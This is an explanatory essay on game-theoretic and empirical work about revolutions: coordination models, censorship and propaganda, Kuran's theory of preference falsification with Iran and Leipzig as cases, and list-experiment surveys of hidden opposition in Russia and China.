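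The exact tipping point depends heavily on the assumptions. The upward chain needs people who would act even if nobody else did. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, even the angriest citizen won't revolt alone, so there is one stable outcome in which a revolt may happen and another in which it never does. Two countries could then be equally poor and equally repressed, with only one ever at risk of revolution. Barbera and Jackson (2016), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, also keep several possible outcomes because they consider them important in practice. All of these models assume that people are more willing to join when they expect more company, unlike the students in the Hong Kong experiment. It is safer to conclude more generally that people who know a regime is beatable may leave it in place because they are unsure of one another, since this doesn't require an exact figure.

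### News that everyone hears

A report that everyone sees can have a much larger effect than its accuracy justifies, because each reader also learns what the others have learned. Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce the obvious.

The formulas of Angeletos and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose that *c* is still 0.7 and that people's private readings of the regime's strength still have a standard error of 5 points. Everyone also reads a newspaper that estimates this strength with a standard error of 20 points. A sensible reader would give the newspaper about 6 per cent of the weight and her private reading the rest. If the newspaper's estimate fell from 50 to 10 per cent, her own estimate would fall by only about 2 points. But she would become much more confident that others would join a revolt, so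 the tipping point would rise from 17 to 47 per cent, and a revolt could topple many regimes that were safe before.

If the newspaper is accurate enough, the regime's fate again depends on what people expect of each other, much as it does when θ is common knowledge. If the newspaper has a standard error of 10 points, private readings need a standard error of about 2.5 points or less to guarantee a single outcome regardless of what the newspaper prints.

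The game theorist Michael Chwe applied similar reasoning to ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001), arguing that public rituals help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. His evidence included television advertising. Companies selling products that people want more when others have them, such as a new type of computer, tended to pay more per viewer for popular programmes, where viewers know that many others are watching. This supports his account but doesn't prove it, because advertisers may have other reasons to pay extra for a large audience.

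A failed revolt is also public news. If a first attack would have toppled every regime weaker than 0.3, and this regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that the regime is stronger than that. Angeletos and colleagues show that nobody will attack again without new information. Further attacks become possible if people initially thought the regime was strong and private information keeps arriving. Long periods in which no revolt is possible can then be followed by periods in which one may or may not break out. Even if the regime's strength determines whether it eventually falls, it does not determine when.

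A rising autocrat could therefore benefit from an early challenge that fails, even if he gains no new powers from it. But the main version of this model holds the regime's strength constant. A failed protest that visibly divided the army would weaken the regime and could encourage people to try again.

### Talking before a revolt

If people stay home because they are unsure of one another, talking may help, but models differ on whether it always does. In Chwe's models of communication networks, as Bueno de Mesquita summarises them, extra information always makes coordination easier, even when it reveals that some people are reluctant. Barbera and Jackson, however, find that a little information can make a revolt impossible.

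Suppose supporters of a revolt make up either 60 or 30 per cent of the population, and people initially think the two figures equally likely. The revolt needs half the population to succeed, and supporters will join if they are at least 60 per cent sure that it will. A supporter's own discontent is a clue that discontent is common, so she puts the chance of the higher figure at 67 per cent. If nobody talks, all the supporters can join, and they will win if they make up 60 per cent of the population.

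Now suppose each person learns the views of one random stranger. A supporter who meets another supporter becomes 80 per cent sure that they are in the majority. One who meets an opponent becomes only 53 per cent sure and stays home. Even if supporters make up 60 per cent of the population, four in ten will meet an opponent, so at most 36 per cent of the population will turn out, which is too few to win. Supporters who met another supporter can work this out, so they stay home too.

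Talking can also make a revolt possible. If a third of the population was enough to win but supporters needed to be 70 per cent sure of success, nobody would join without talking. But if 60 per cent of the population were supporters and each person talked to one other at random, the supporters who met a fellow supporter would make up 36 per cent of the population, enough to win. With many conversations, people learn how many supporters there really are, and in the model revolts happen exactly when they will succeed. With fewer conversations, people may learn just enough to doubt one another. In practice, people mostly talk to others who share their views, so a friend's agreement is weaker evidence of wide support than a stranger's.

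Barbera and Jackson also explain why people hold demonstrations when a poll or a social media campaign would be easier. Many people would like a new government but won't take risks to get one, and they can say they support a revolt without giving anything up. Those who turn up at a demonstration have given up time and perhaps risked arrest, so their numbers are better evidence of how many would join a revolt. Moderates who would never have gone first can count them and decide whether to follow.

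Guerrilla attacks can provide similar evidence. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a small group of extremists depends on the public for shelter, supplies and recruits, so a successful campaign of violence suggests that many people oppose the government. A campaign that does worse than people expected has the opposite effect. But extremists invest in violence mainly where people are already prepared to revolt together. If revolutions often follow such campaigns, it could be because the extremists chose countries where revolt was already likely, not because their attacks changed anyone's mind.

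### Censorship and propaganda

A ruler who wants to keep people from coordinating has more reason to suppress a planned gathering than a complaint. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could delete them, then checked which ones were deleted. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to be deleted than others. Censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds together, even when those posts supported the government.

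This fits the distinction between cheap talk and costly action. If complaints alone were enough to start a revolt, leaving them online would be reckless. The government may also have tolerated them because they could help it identify corrupt or unpopular local officials. The study is from the early 2010s, and Chinese censorship may have changed since.

Propaganda can work even on people who know that the government is exaggerating. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a ruler who can pay to make his regime look stronger than it is. In the earlier table, 68 per cent of people attack a regime whose strength is 25 per cent, but only 6 per cent attack one whose strength is 35 per cent. A 10-point exaggeration would therefore save the weaker regime if people took it at face value.

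The citizens in Edmond's model know that rulers exaggerate, but regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, so nobody can tell exactly how much to discount their claims. If the citizens could pool what they knew and act as one, the propaganda would fail.

More information can make this problem worse. When citizens have many reports, their readings cluster, so a small exaggeration can move nearly all of them across the cutoff at once. A ruler who influences the media may therefore want people to hear more of it. Edmond gives the example of Nazi Germany, which heavily subsidised radios. More reliable reporting has the opposite effect, and in his model a given percentage rise in reliability matters exactly twice as much as the same rise in quantity. That ratio comes from the algebra, not from data on real regimes. Social media may increase both quantity and reliability, and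 if it increases them by similar percentages, the regime in the model becomes less likely to survive.

Some rulers cut off people's communications. Edmond reports that Google's services became inaccessible in Egypt for five days from 28 January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Mubarak resigned two weeks after the shutdown began. Everyone notices when a service that millions of people use goes down, and Egyptians could reasonably have taken the shutdown as a sign that the government was worried.

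## Kuran's theory of hidden opposition and sudden revolt

Rulers distort what people know about a regime's strength, but ordinary people also mislead one another. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) bases a theory of revolution on *preference falsification*, the misstating of one's private preference under social or political pressure. A person's private preference is what she would choose in a secret ballot, and her public preference is what she says or shows in front of others. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, and the opposition keeps looking weak because so many of them do this.

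Kuran tries to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone yet seem inevitable a few years later. His main cases are the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. He excludes coups that merely replace one group of leaders with another, and regimes that fall after long civil wars.

### Reputation and integrity

In the model, two organised parties compete over how to run society. The government's programme sits at 0 on a scale and the opposition's at 1, and neither party will move. Everyone else has a private preference, *x*, somewhere on the scale. Someone whose *x* is 0.8 is much closer to the opposition than to the government, but she may support either in public. Sitting on the fence earns her no reputation with anyone, and Kuran assumes that nobody finds it worthwhile. She backs the opposition when

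*F*(*S*ᵉ) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*ᵉ) + *N*(1 − *x*)

- *S*ᵉ is the share of people she expects to back the opposition openly, so 1 − *S*ᵉ is the share she expects to back the government. Influential people count for more, so an army lieutenant in the capital adds more to a side's share than a peasant in a remote region.
- *F* is the reputation she gains by siding with the opposition, and *f* is what she gains by siding with the government. Each includes companionship and material rewards, and each grows with the size of the side she joins.
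- *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer her public position is to her private one. She gets *N*(*x*) if she backs the opposition and *N*(1 − *x*) if she backs the government.

Suppose reputation is worth 10 points times the share of people on one's side, and integrity is worth 10 points times how closely one's public stance matches one's private view. Ana's *x* is 0.8. If she expects 10 per cent of people to back the opposition, joining them gives her 1 + 8 = 9 points and backing the government gives her 9 + 2 = 11, so she keeps quiet. If she expects 30 per cent, joining the opposition gives her 11 points and backing the government gives her 9, so she speaks out. She switches at 20 per cent. Her neighbour, who mostly likes the government and has an *x* of 0.2, switches only at 80 per cent.

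Suppose the government also gives loyal people better jobs, worth 6 points. Ana then waits until she expects 50 per cent of people to oppose the government openly. Even someone who wants everything the opposition stands for (*x* = 1) stays silent until she expects 30 per cent. If everyone in the country felt that way, they could still all support the government in public.

Like Tullock, Kuran leaves out the benefits of the new order, because one person has almost no influence over which side wins. But Kuran includes the wish to be honest, which free-riding can't remove because nobody else can be honest on Ana's behalf. Tullock's actor has no such wish. With the original numbers he would join the larger side, so Ana and her neighbour would both switch at 50 per cent, whatever they privately thought. That describes Iran poorly, because the Shah's supporters deserted him at different times and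 some held out, at great risk, even after he had fallen. In Kuran's model, the people who liked him most waited longest because switching required the biggest lie.

### Where public opinion comes to rest

People's expectations of one another may be wrong, and Kuran works out what happens as they correct them. For each level of expected opposition, *S*ᵉ, there is a private preference at which a person is torn between the two sides. Kuran calls this the threshold function and writes it *x*(*S*ᵉ). Everyone with a higher private preference joins the opposition. If *g*(*x*) is the share of people whose private preferences lie above *x*, the share who actually join is

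*S* = *g*(*x*(*S*ᵉ))

Public opinion is at rest when the opposition people see (*S*) equals the opposition they expected (*S*ᵉ). If they see more, they raise their expectations and others join. If they see less, some go back to supporting the government.

In Kuran's first example, if people expect 70 per cent of the population to back the opposition, those with private preferences above 0.5 will join it. Only 20 per cent have preferences that high, so expectations fall, more people drop out, and eventually nobody opposes the government. No burst of optimism could start a revolution in this society.

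His next two societies each have three rest points. In one, private discontent has grown, and public opinion can rest at 0, 0.5 or 0.8. In the other, the opposition has also become better at rewarding its supporters, and the rest points are 0, 0.2 and 1. The middle point is unstable in both societies. If people expect slightly less opposition than the middle point, opposition shrinks to nothing, and if they expect slightly more, it grows to the highest point.

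Kuran combines these figures into a measure of *revolutionary potential*. He takes the size of the change a revolution would bring, subtracts the jump in expectations needed to start it, and divides the result by the largest possible change.

| Society | Jump needed to start a revolution | Open opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little private discontent | No jump is enough | None | 0 |
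| More discontent | 50 points | 80% | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| More discontent and a better-resourced opposition | 20 points | 100% | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

A visitor couldn't tell the three societies apart, because in each one everyone publicly supports the government. The measure is fairly crude, because a society in which a 10-point jump would raise open opposition to 40 per cent also scores 0.3, although Kuran reserves the word "revolution" for shifts of more than 50 points.

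### What can start a revolution

According to Kuran, a sudden rise in expected opposition can start a revolution, but only in a society that already has a tipping point. In the third society, convincing people that more than 20 per cent of them really supported the opposition would be enough to start one.

A change in the rewards for taking sides can do more, because it shifts the threshold function. The opposition may receive money from abroad, or the ruling group may begin to quarrel. Either can create a tipping point where there was none, and a large enough shift can also start the revolution by making zero opposition unsustainable. But in one of Kuran's examples, even a dramatic shift brings only 5 per cent of people into open opposition, because private opinion is still too favourable to the government for the rest to follow.

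Kuran finds that growing private discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but can't start one by itself. In another example, 20 per cent of the population comes to want everything the opposition stands for, but nobody says so because each would be speaking out alone. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal's remark that no village ever revolted "merely because it was hungry". He also cites research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

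*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, presents the theory in terms of thresholds. These work like Granovetter's, but each person's threshold depends on the balance between reputation and integrity. It therefore falls if she becomes angrier or if dissent would harm her less.

In an example with ten people, the thresholds for speaking out are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent of the group. The first person speaks out whatever the others do, which brings open opposition to 10 per cent, where it stays. Then an official insults the second person, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She speaks out, and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That brings out the third person, who brings out the fourth, and so on, until nine of the ten openly oppose the government and only the loyalist with a threshold of 100 still supports it.

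A much larger rise in anger among other members of the group might have changed nothing. If the second person's threshold had stayed at 20 and those of the fourth to the ninth had all fallen to 20, the group's combined thresholds would have dropped by 210 points instead of 10, but there would still be only one open opponent. A pollster who measured average discontent would have wrongly expected this group to revolt, rather than the one in which only the second person's threshold fell.

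Private anger starts the revolt in this example because one of the ten will speak out alone. This seems to contradict the 1989 result, but in Kuran's earlier examples the initial rewards for loyalty are so great that not even the angriest person will go first. Making people angrier therefore has no visible effect. Where a few dissidents already speak openly, growing discontent may be enough to start a revolt.

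### Iran, 1978–79

Kuran considers Iran his most significant case. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi went into exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. Demonstrations had begun, but the CIA regarded them as minor disturbances that his police could handle. The Soviet Union supported him until the last few weeks, and China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan did so almost to the end. In May 1978 the Shah's wife asked who Khomeini was. In June the Shah still believed that the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe, and the leaders of Iran's pro-Soviet Communist Party agreed with him.

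Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the movement against the Shah, publicly declared that the monarchy was about to collapse. In the spring of 1978, however, he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, the month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

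Governments may keep supporting an ally they expect to fall, so British or Soviet policy is weak evidence of what their analysts foresaw. Khomeini's private doubts are stronger evidence, since he knew the movement well and badly wanted it to win.

Before the revolution, Iranians had revealed little of their opposition to the Shah. When he founded the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years earlier, most politically important people rushed to join it, though many later said they had resented having to. Senior officials criticised the Shah's lavish celebration of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy only among family and close friends. Several clerics who later became prominent had kept their criticism mild, and some had worked for organisations linked to the government. Kuran concedes that anyone who has served a fallen regime has a strong incentive to say they did so out of fear, so these recollections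 may exaggerate how many people had been hiding their opposition.

In Kuran's account, the Shah himself made dissent less risky. To avoid seeming to give in to President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign, he acted first, giving newspapers more freedom and allowing open trials for civilians in military tribunals. Later he wavered over using force against the crowds, perhaps because cancer treatment had impaired his judgment.

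*Revolution without Revolutionaries* (2017), whose author was among the young people involved, describes how the opposition used such openings. Poetry evenings at the Goethe Institute and Aryamehr University in Tehran drew thousands and became a place to denounce the government's repression. People who attended could see that thousands of others were listening to the same criticism. Moderate religious figures started giving lectures, and students held street demonstrations. Then seminarians in Qom protested against a newspaper article that disparaged Khomeini, and deaths at protests led to further protests.

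Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to persuade the Shah's supporters that the Shah would soon fall. The Shah had an army of 700,000, and winning over a soldier mattered more than winning over a civilian. Khomeini therefore told his followers not to attack soldiers, even those who fired on them, and repeatedly called the troops the demonstrators' brothers. He also appealed to groups that wanted very different things. The poor expected him to redistribute wealth, while Marxists expected a democracy in which they could prepare their own revolution. As his victory became more likely, more and more government employees joined the strikes, partly because they feared punishment for having stayed loyal.

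The Shah tried concessions, such as abolishing the Women's Ministry and jailing some of his former ministers. But Kuran points out that by then hardly anyone would have believed that the Shah had suddenly come to support the opposition's programme.

France had gone through something similar. Alexis de Tocqueville, whose history of the French Revolution appeared in 1856, observed that a bad government is usually in most danger when it starts to reform. Russia's revolution owed more to coincidence. On 23 February 1917, food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day all happened to fill the streets of Petrograd at once. Petrograd's usual regiments were away at the front, and the units of recruits that had replaced them disintegrated when they met the crowd. The dynasty collapsed within four days. Two days before the end, the Tsarina remarked that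 the strikers would probably all stay home if the weather were very cold, and on Kuran's theory she may have been right.

### Why it looks inevitable afterwards

Scores of books and articles have explained the Iranian Revolution, and Kuran complains that nearly all of them make it look predictable. He thinks such explanations are easy to write because a revolution brings hidden grievances into the open. With so many to choose from, a writer can find support for almost any theory.

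After a revolution, people find it prudent to exaggerate their part in it, and many claim to have turned against the old order earlier than they did. Historians who believe them will think the country was close to revolt long before it was.

Kuran also blames two mental shortcuts. One is the availability heuristic, which is relying on whatever information comes to mind most easily. Once historians know that a revolution happened in Russia in 1917, the strikes of the preceding decades stand out. They tend to overlook that strikes were far rarer in the last of those decades than in the one before, and that the war set off a wave of nationalist support for the Tsar. The other is the representativeness heuristic, which leads people to expect causes to resemble their effects, and so to look for a great cause behind a great upheaval. In Iran, the disappointment that followed the fall in oil revenues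 after 1975 seems to fit, although the economic shocks of the 1970s also hit groups in Turkey, Brazil and India very hard, and none of those countries had a revolution.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s that people who know how something turned out overestimate what they and others could have known beforehand. Training reduced this error but did not eliminate it. Even Tocqueville, whom Kuran praises for working almost entirely from documents written before the French Revolution, concluded that chance had played no part in its outbreak.

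This argument weakens the usual evidence that revolutions are inevitable, but it doesn't prove that they are avoidable. A fatal heart attack can be both unforeseen and unpreventable. A historian would have to know Iranians' thresholds to show that some small change would have saved the Shah, and no record of them exists.

*Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, and Kuran restated the prediction in the title of *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). Honest opinion polls could make surprises rarer. In 1989 he hoped researchers might soon be able to track a society's revolutionary potential, though he warned that announcing a high figure could start a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. In communist Czechoslovakia, the official bulletin of polling results carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant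 for the public, which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

### The same process in reverse

Kuran's model is about existing regimes. Applying it to the rise of an autocrat goes further than he did, although he notes that the same formula can measure the potential for a counter-revolution. Here the autocrat's side takes the government's place in the model, and the people who defend the old rules take the opposition's. At first almost everyone defends the courts and elections openly, and they risk little by doing so. Whenever one of them falls silent, the others gain less by speaking and more by going along.

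In a hypothetical group of ten judges, editors and politicians, everyone privately wants to keep the old rules. The bravest will defend the rules publicly even if no one else does. The next will do so as long as one other person does, the next needs two others, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs all nine. At first, all ten speak out. Then the autocrat jails one of them.

| Whom the autocrat jails | How many still speak |
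|---|---|
| The person who needs nine others | 9 |
| The person who needs four others | 4 |
| The person who would speak alone | 0 |

If the autocrat jails the bravest, the most cautious person, who needs to hear nine others speak, hears only eight and stops. The next most cautious needs eight and now hears seven, so he stops too, and so on until no one speaks. None of the ten has changed his mind about the old rules, but a newcomer who heard no one defending them might well conclude that no one wanted them.

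Releasing the prisoner would bring all ten back, one after another. But if the second bravest had become a little more careful in the meantime and needed two others to speak first instead of one, the released prisoner would speak alone. The example assumes that the arrest itself changes nobody's feelings. In practice, jailing an admired judge can backfire by making some people angry enough to speak up.

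Kuran's figures suggest how far an autocrat must reduce expected opposition before open opposition collapses. In the society with rest points at 0, 0.5 and 0.8, suppose 80 per cent of people openly defend the old rules. He must bring expected opposition below 50 per cent. If the rest points are 0, 0.2 and 1, he must bring it from 100 per cent to below 20. The second society is therefore harder to silence, and also readier to overthrow an autocrat already in power. But these tipping points change as the autocrat gains control of jobs, licences and prosecutions. Loyalty becomes more advantageous, and a level of open opposition that once sustained itself may no longer do so.

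After Khomeini took power in Iran in 1979, he silenced some of the people who had helped him. Many who had marched against the Shah had a great deal to lose under clerical rule, and some senior clerics disagreed with Khomeini's plans. The new regime executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. It also closed the universities for two years and made criticism of Islam punishable. Kuran argues that leaders who have just seen one regime lose its support have good reason to fear losing their own, because they can't tell sincere followers from people who joined to be safe. But the repression was so severe that many Iranians may have kept quiet whatever their neighbours did.

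A rising autocrat in a democracy usually can't go that far, but people hide their preferences under much milder pressure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example in *Preference Falsification* (2025). A US senator voted against confirming a friend of his for a government job. When she asked why, he replied that "more people supported you than voted for you". His reply suggested that he supported her, but his vote made him look like an opponent.

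In *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein recalls a former Nazi named Karl who, when asked about opposition under Hitler, replied, "How would anybody know?" Karl added that whether a man says he is opposed depends on where he is and whom he is talking to. He describes the difficulty well, though a former Nazi has an obvious motive for claiming that nobody could have known.

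Some people stay silent because they support the leader and have no opposition to hide. Svolik's election figures suggest that many elected autocrats have large numbers of such supporters. The reverse cascade concerns only people who would defend the old rules if enough others did, and an observer can't easily tell them apart from the leader's supporters.

### When silence changes what people think

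The 1989 model assumes that private preferences don't depend on what people hear in public, but Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) drops this assumption. Econlib's *Why does the adult world seem a lot like high school?* describes his claim that preference falsification corrupts public discussion and, through it, human knowledge. According to the teaching site Living Economics, private opinion itself eventually moves against whatever is publicly out of favour. For instance, someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may never think of the idea.

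This would help a rising autocrat over time. People who remember independent courts may still want them in private, but if they never say why, their children have little chance to learn the reasons. The hidden opposition gradually shrinks, and so does the potential for revolt. This is one explanation for the habit of obedience that La Boétie described.

The change can be slow or incomplete. After four decades of communism in Eastern Europe, genuine support for the regimes was still very thin, according to Shelli Gimelstein's summary of *Now out of Never* (2013). A tiny number of citizens had kept expressing dissent in Western and independent publications, which may have helped keep some forbidden arguments alive.

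## How well the evidence supports Kuran's theory

Researchers can try to measure hidden opposition by surveying people while the ruler is still in power, which avoids the exaggerated recollections that follow a revolution. But people who hide their opinions from their neighbours will probably hide them from an interviewer too.

### Measuring hidden opposition

Researchers try to get round this with a *list experiment*. They divide people at random into two groups, show each person a list of items, and ask how many she agrees with, but not which ones. Both groups see the same harmless items, and the second group also sees a sensitive one. If 30% of people agree with the sensitive item, the second group's average count should be about 0.3 higher. The difference between the averages therefore estimates the share of people who agree, without any individual revealing her opinion.

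*Is Putin’s popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for President Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the lists, which named three other Russian politicians. People who saw only those three supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference is 0.81, so about 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly.

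The method doesn't protect people who support nobody on the list. Someone who says "zero" reveals that she doesn't support Putin, so she may say "one" to be safe. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo on the same surveys, reports that 37 per cent of those who saw Putin's name on the list said "one". If all of them were lying, his support would fall to 44 per cent, but many of them probably did support Putin and none of the others.

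An error in the other direction, called *artificial deflation*, mattered more. People tend to miss items when a list gets longer, which makes the added item look less popular than it is. To check for it, the researchers ran the same test on the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had little reason to lie.

| | Asked directly | List estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 points |
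| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 points |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 points |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 points |

The gap grew for Castro as well as for Putin, so the growth in Putin's gap does not by itself show that Russians had become afraid. Fear was plausible, because Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and the authorities arrested him in January 2021. But subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 1 point in 2021 and 7 in 2022, and each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points.

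Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some dishonest answers. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that Russians hid their dislike of Castro and of Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, but spoke freely about Navalny. About a fifth of Russians said they supported Navalny, and the lists gave similar figures. If people undercounted him on the lists too, his real support was higher than they admitted, so the same data may point to some hidden opposition.

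List experiments in China have found larger gaps between direct and indirect answers. Two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, included both direct and list questions about the Chinese Communist Party's rule. The table gives the direct answers from June.

| | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Thinks the government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
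| Thinks China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason. The lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting.

The Russian results make it hard to know how much of the Chinese gap comes from undercounting. The differences between ethnic groups are better evidence of fear. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority, to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, their support was about 20 points lower than Han support. Undercounting could produce this reversal only if it were much worse among minorities. Fear is an obvious explanation, because the government represses minorities more harshly.

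Surveys taken before and after a political purge in Shanghai in 2006 also suggest that people hid their views out of fear. After the purge, residents expressed more support for the government, while the researchers' indirect measure of their actual support fell. But an earlier list experiment in China found no dishonesty, and *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) notes that Chinese respondents' answers were no more politically correct when they were told that the Communist Party was connected with a survey. They may have assumed that the Party would see their answers anyway.

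The choice of questions is another weakness. Some researchers infer dishonesty by comparing answers to sensitive and harmless questions, but Baik and Shen (2025) point out in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* that these researchers usually rely on their own knowledge of the field to decide which questions are sensitive. Baik and Shen propose sorting respondents by the overall pattern of their answers instead.

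Many people in autocracies probably hide their opposition, but the Russian surveys give no reason to assume that most supporters of a popular autocrat are pretending.

### When people learn what others think

Kuran's theory also depends on people responding to how much support a ruler seems to have. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. One group was told that about two thirds of Russians supported Putin, and that this was a strong and stable majority. A second group was given the same figure but told it was lower than in recent years. A third group received neither message. Both messages were true, because Putin's approval rating had fallen from over 80 per cent to a little over 60.

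The negative message reduced support for Putin by 6 to 11 points, while the positive one had no measurable effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the positive message may have contained nothing new. But they also cite a December 2021 survey in which only about 42 per cent of Russians thought that most people supported the president, so the message should have been new to many.

In the largest survey, of more than 16,000 people, the researchers followed the messages with a list experiment. If bad news about Putin had merely encouraged secret opponents to be honest, it would have changed the direct answers much more than the list estimate. Instead, support fell by 11 points in the direct answers and 12 in the list estimate. Undercounting should be about the same whichever message people heard, so it shouldn't affect this comparison. The researchers conclude that people had really changed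 their minds, though the true fall behind the list estimate could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points.

This experiment supports Kuran's claim that a ruler's apparent popularity helps keep him in power, but it suggests a different mechanism. In Kuran's 1989 model, people's private preferences stay the same and only what they express in public changes. The Russians in this experiment seem to have liked Putin less once they thought he was less popular. His support could therefore collapse quickly even if nobody had been lying about it.

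News about elections can have a similar effect. *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026) reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of Russian voters. Hearing that turnout was high increased trust in the government, and hearing that it was low reduced it. The change came mainly from government supporters and people who believed the elections were honest. This fits poorly with a theory about secret opponents, although a ruler who loses his supporters' trust is also in trouble.

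In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) used an online game to study how many people must change sides before the rest follow. Players saw a picture of a person and, in each turn, tried to type the same name as a randomly chosen partner. They won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 if they didn't. Once nearly everyone in a group had settled on one name, players working for the researchers all began typing a different one and kept typing it for the rest of the game.

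The researchers ran ten trials, and the new name replaced the old one only in the five where their players made up at least a quarter of the group. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent.

The researchers had predicted a tipping point near 25 per cent from a model in which players choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 turns. The tipping point would fall to just over 10 per cent if players remembered only four turns, and rise to about 40 per cent if they remembered 100. It would be less than 10 per cent if players liked the new name twice as much as the old one.

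None of the players had anything to fear, and the committed minority could not be arrested, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many open dissidents could bring down a government. The experiment is better evidence that a small, persistent group can change what everyone else does. In a democracy, that group could just as well be the autocrat's followers, who insist on a new rule until others find it easier to go along.

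### Leipzig in 1989

In 1989, the year Kuran published his model, communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe. The protests in the East German city of Leipzig show a revolt growing almost week by week. According to the City of Leipzig's *The Peaceful Revolution*, people had prayed for peace and human rights at the Church of St Nicholas since 1982, and from autumn 1988 more and more gathered in its courtyard every Monday. In the summer of 1989, hundreds of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, which had begun to open its border with Austria.

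The figures below for early September and early October come from Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!
Badge* (the SED was East Germany's ruling party). Those for late September and mid-October come from Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*. All the figures are rough, and thousands of people travelled to Leipzig for the march on 9 October.

| Monday | Size of crowd | What happened |
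|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Secret police tore down banners and tried to disperse the crowd |
| 11 September | Growing | Secret police arrested many demonstrators |
| 25 September | 5,000 | First march on the ring road; police did not intervene |
| 2 October | 10,000 | Police used force |
| 9 October | At least 70,000 | 8,000 security forces stood ready but withdrew |
| 16 October | 120,000 | East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post two days later |
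| 23 October | 320,000 | The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November |

The growth looks like a cascade, but it was fastest, at least sevenfold in a week, straight after the police had used force. The 70,000 people who marched on 9 October could not know that the security forces would withdraw, so their reason for marching was not that it had already become safe. Some may have hoped for safety in a large crowd, and others may have been angry about the violence. The later growth is easier to explain, because the withdrawal suggested that marching was now much less risky.

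The political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained the growth of the protests differently in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In Kuran's theory, East Germans already disliked the regime but would show it only when enough others did. In Lohmann's, people knew how badly the regime had treated them but not how badly it had treated everyone else. When a surprisingly large crowd turned out, those who had stayed at home learned that the regime was worse than they had thought.

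Lohmann argued that a protest's effect depends on how its size compares with what people expected. A march of 10,000 is a success if people expected 1,000 but a failure if they expected 50,000. Who comes also matters, because people learn little about the regime when only known radicals turn up and much more when moderates join.

On her account, the demonstrations later faded because everyone knew what the regime was like and had little to learn from another march. But the decline also fits Kuran's account, since East Germans had won free elections by March 1990 and would have had less reason to march.

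The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp criticised Lohmann's model for its unrealistic assumptions and its lack of data on what protesters thought. In his view, surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. They could have been too confident in October 1989 and still have succeeded. But the surveys took place after the victory, and people who know they won may remember having been more confident than they were.

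Kuran's main evidence from East Germany is that the revolution surprised the people who made it. Four months after the Wall opened, the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran reports that 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them. People usually overestimate how much they foresaw, so the share who were completely surprised was probably higher.

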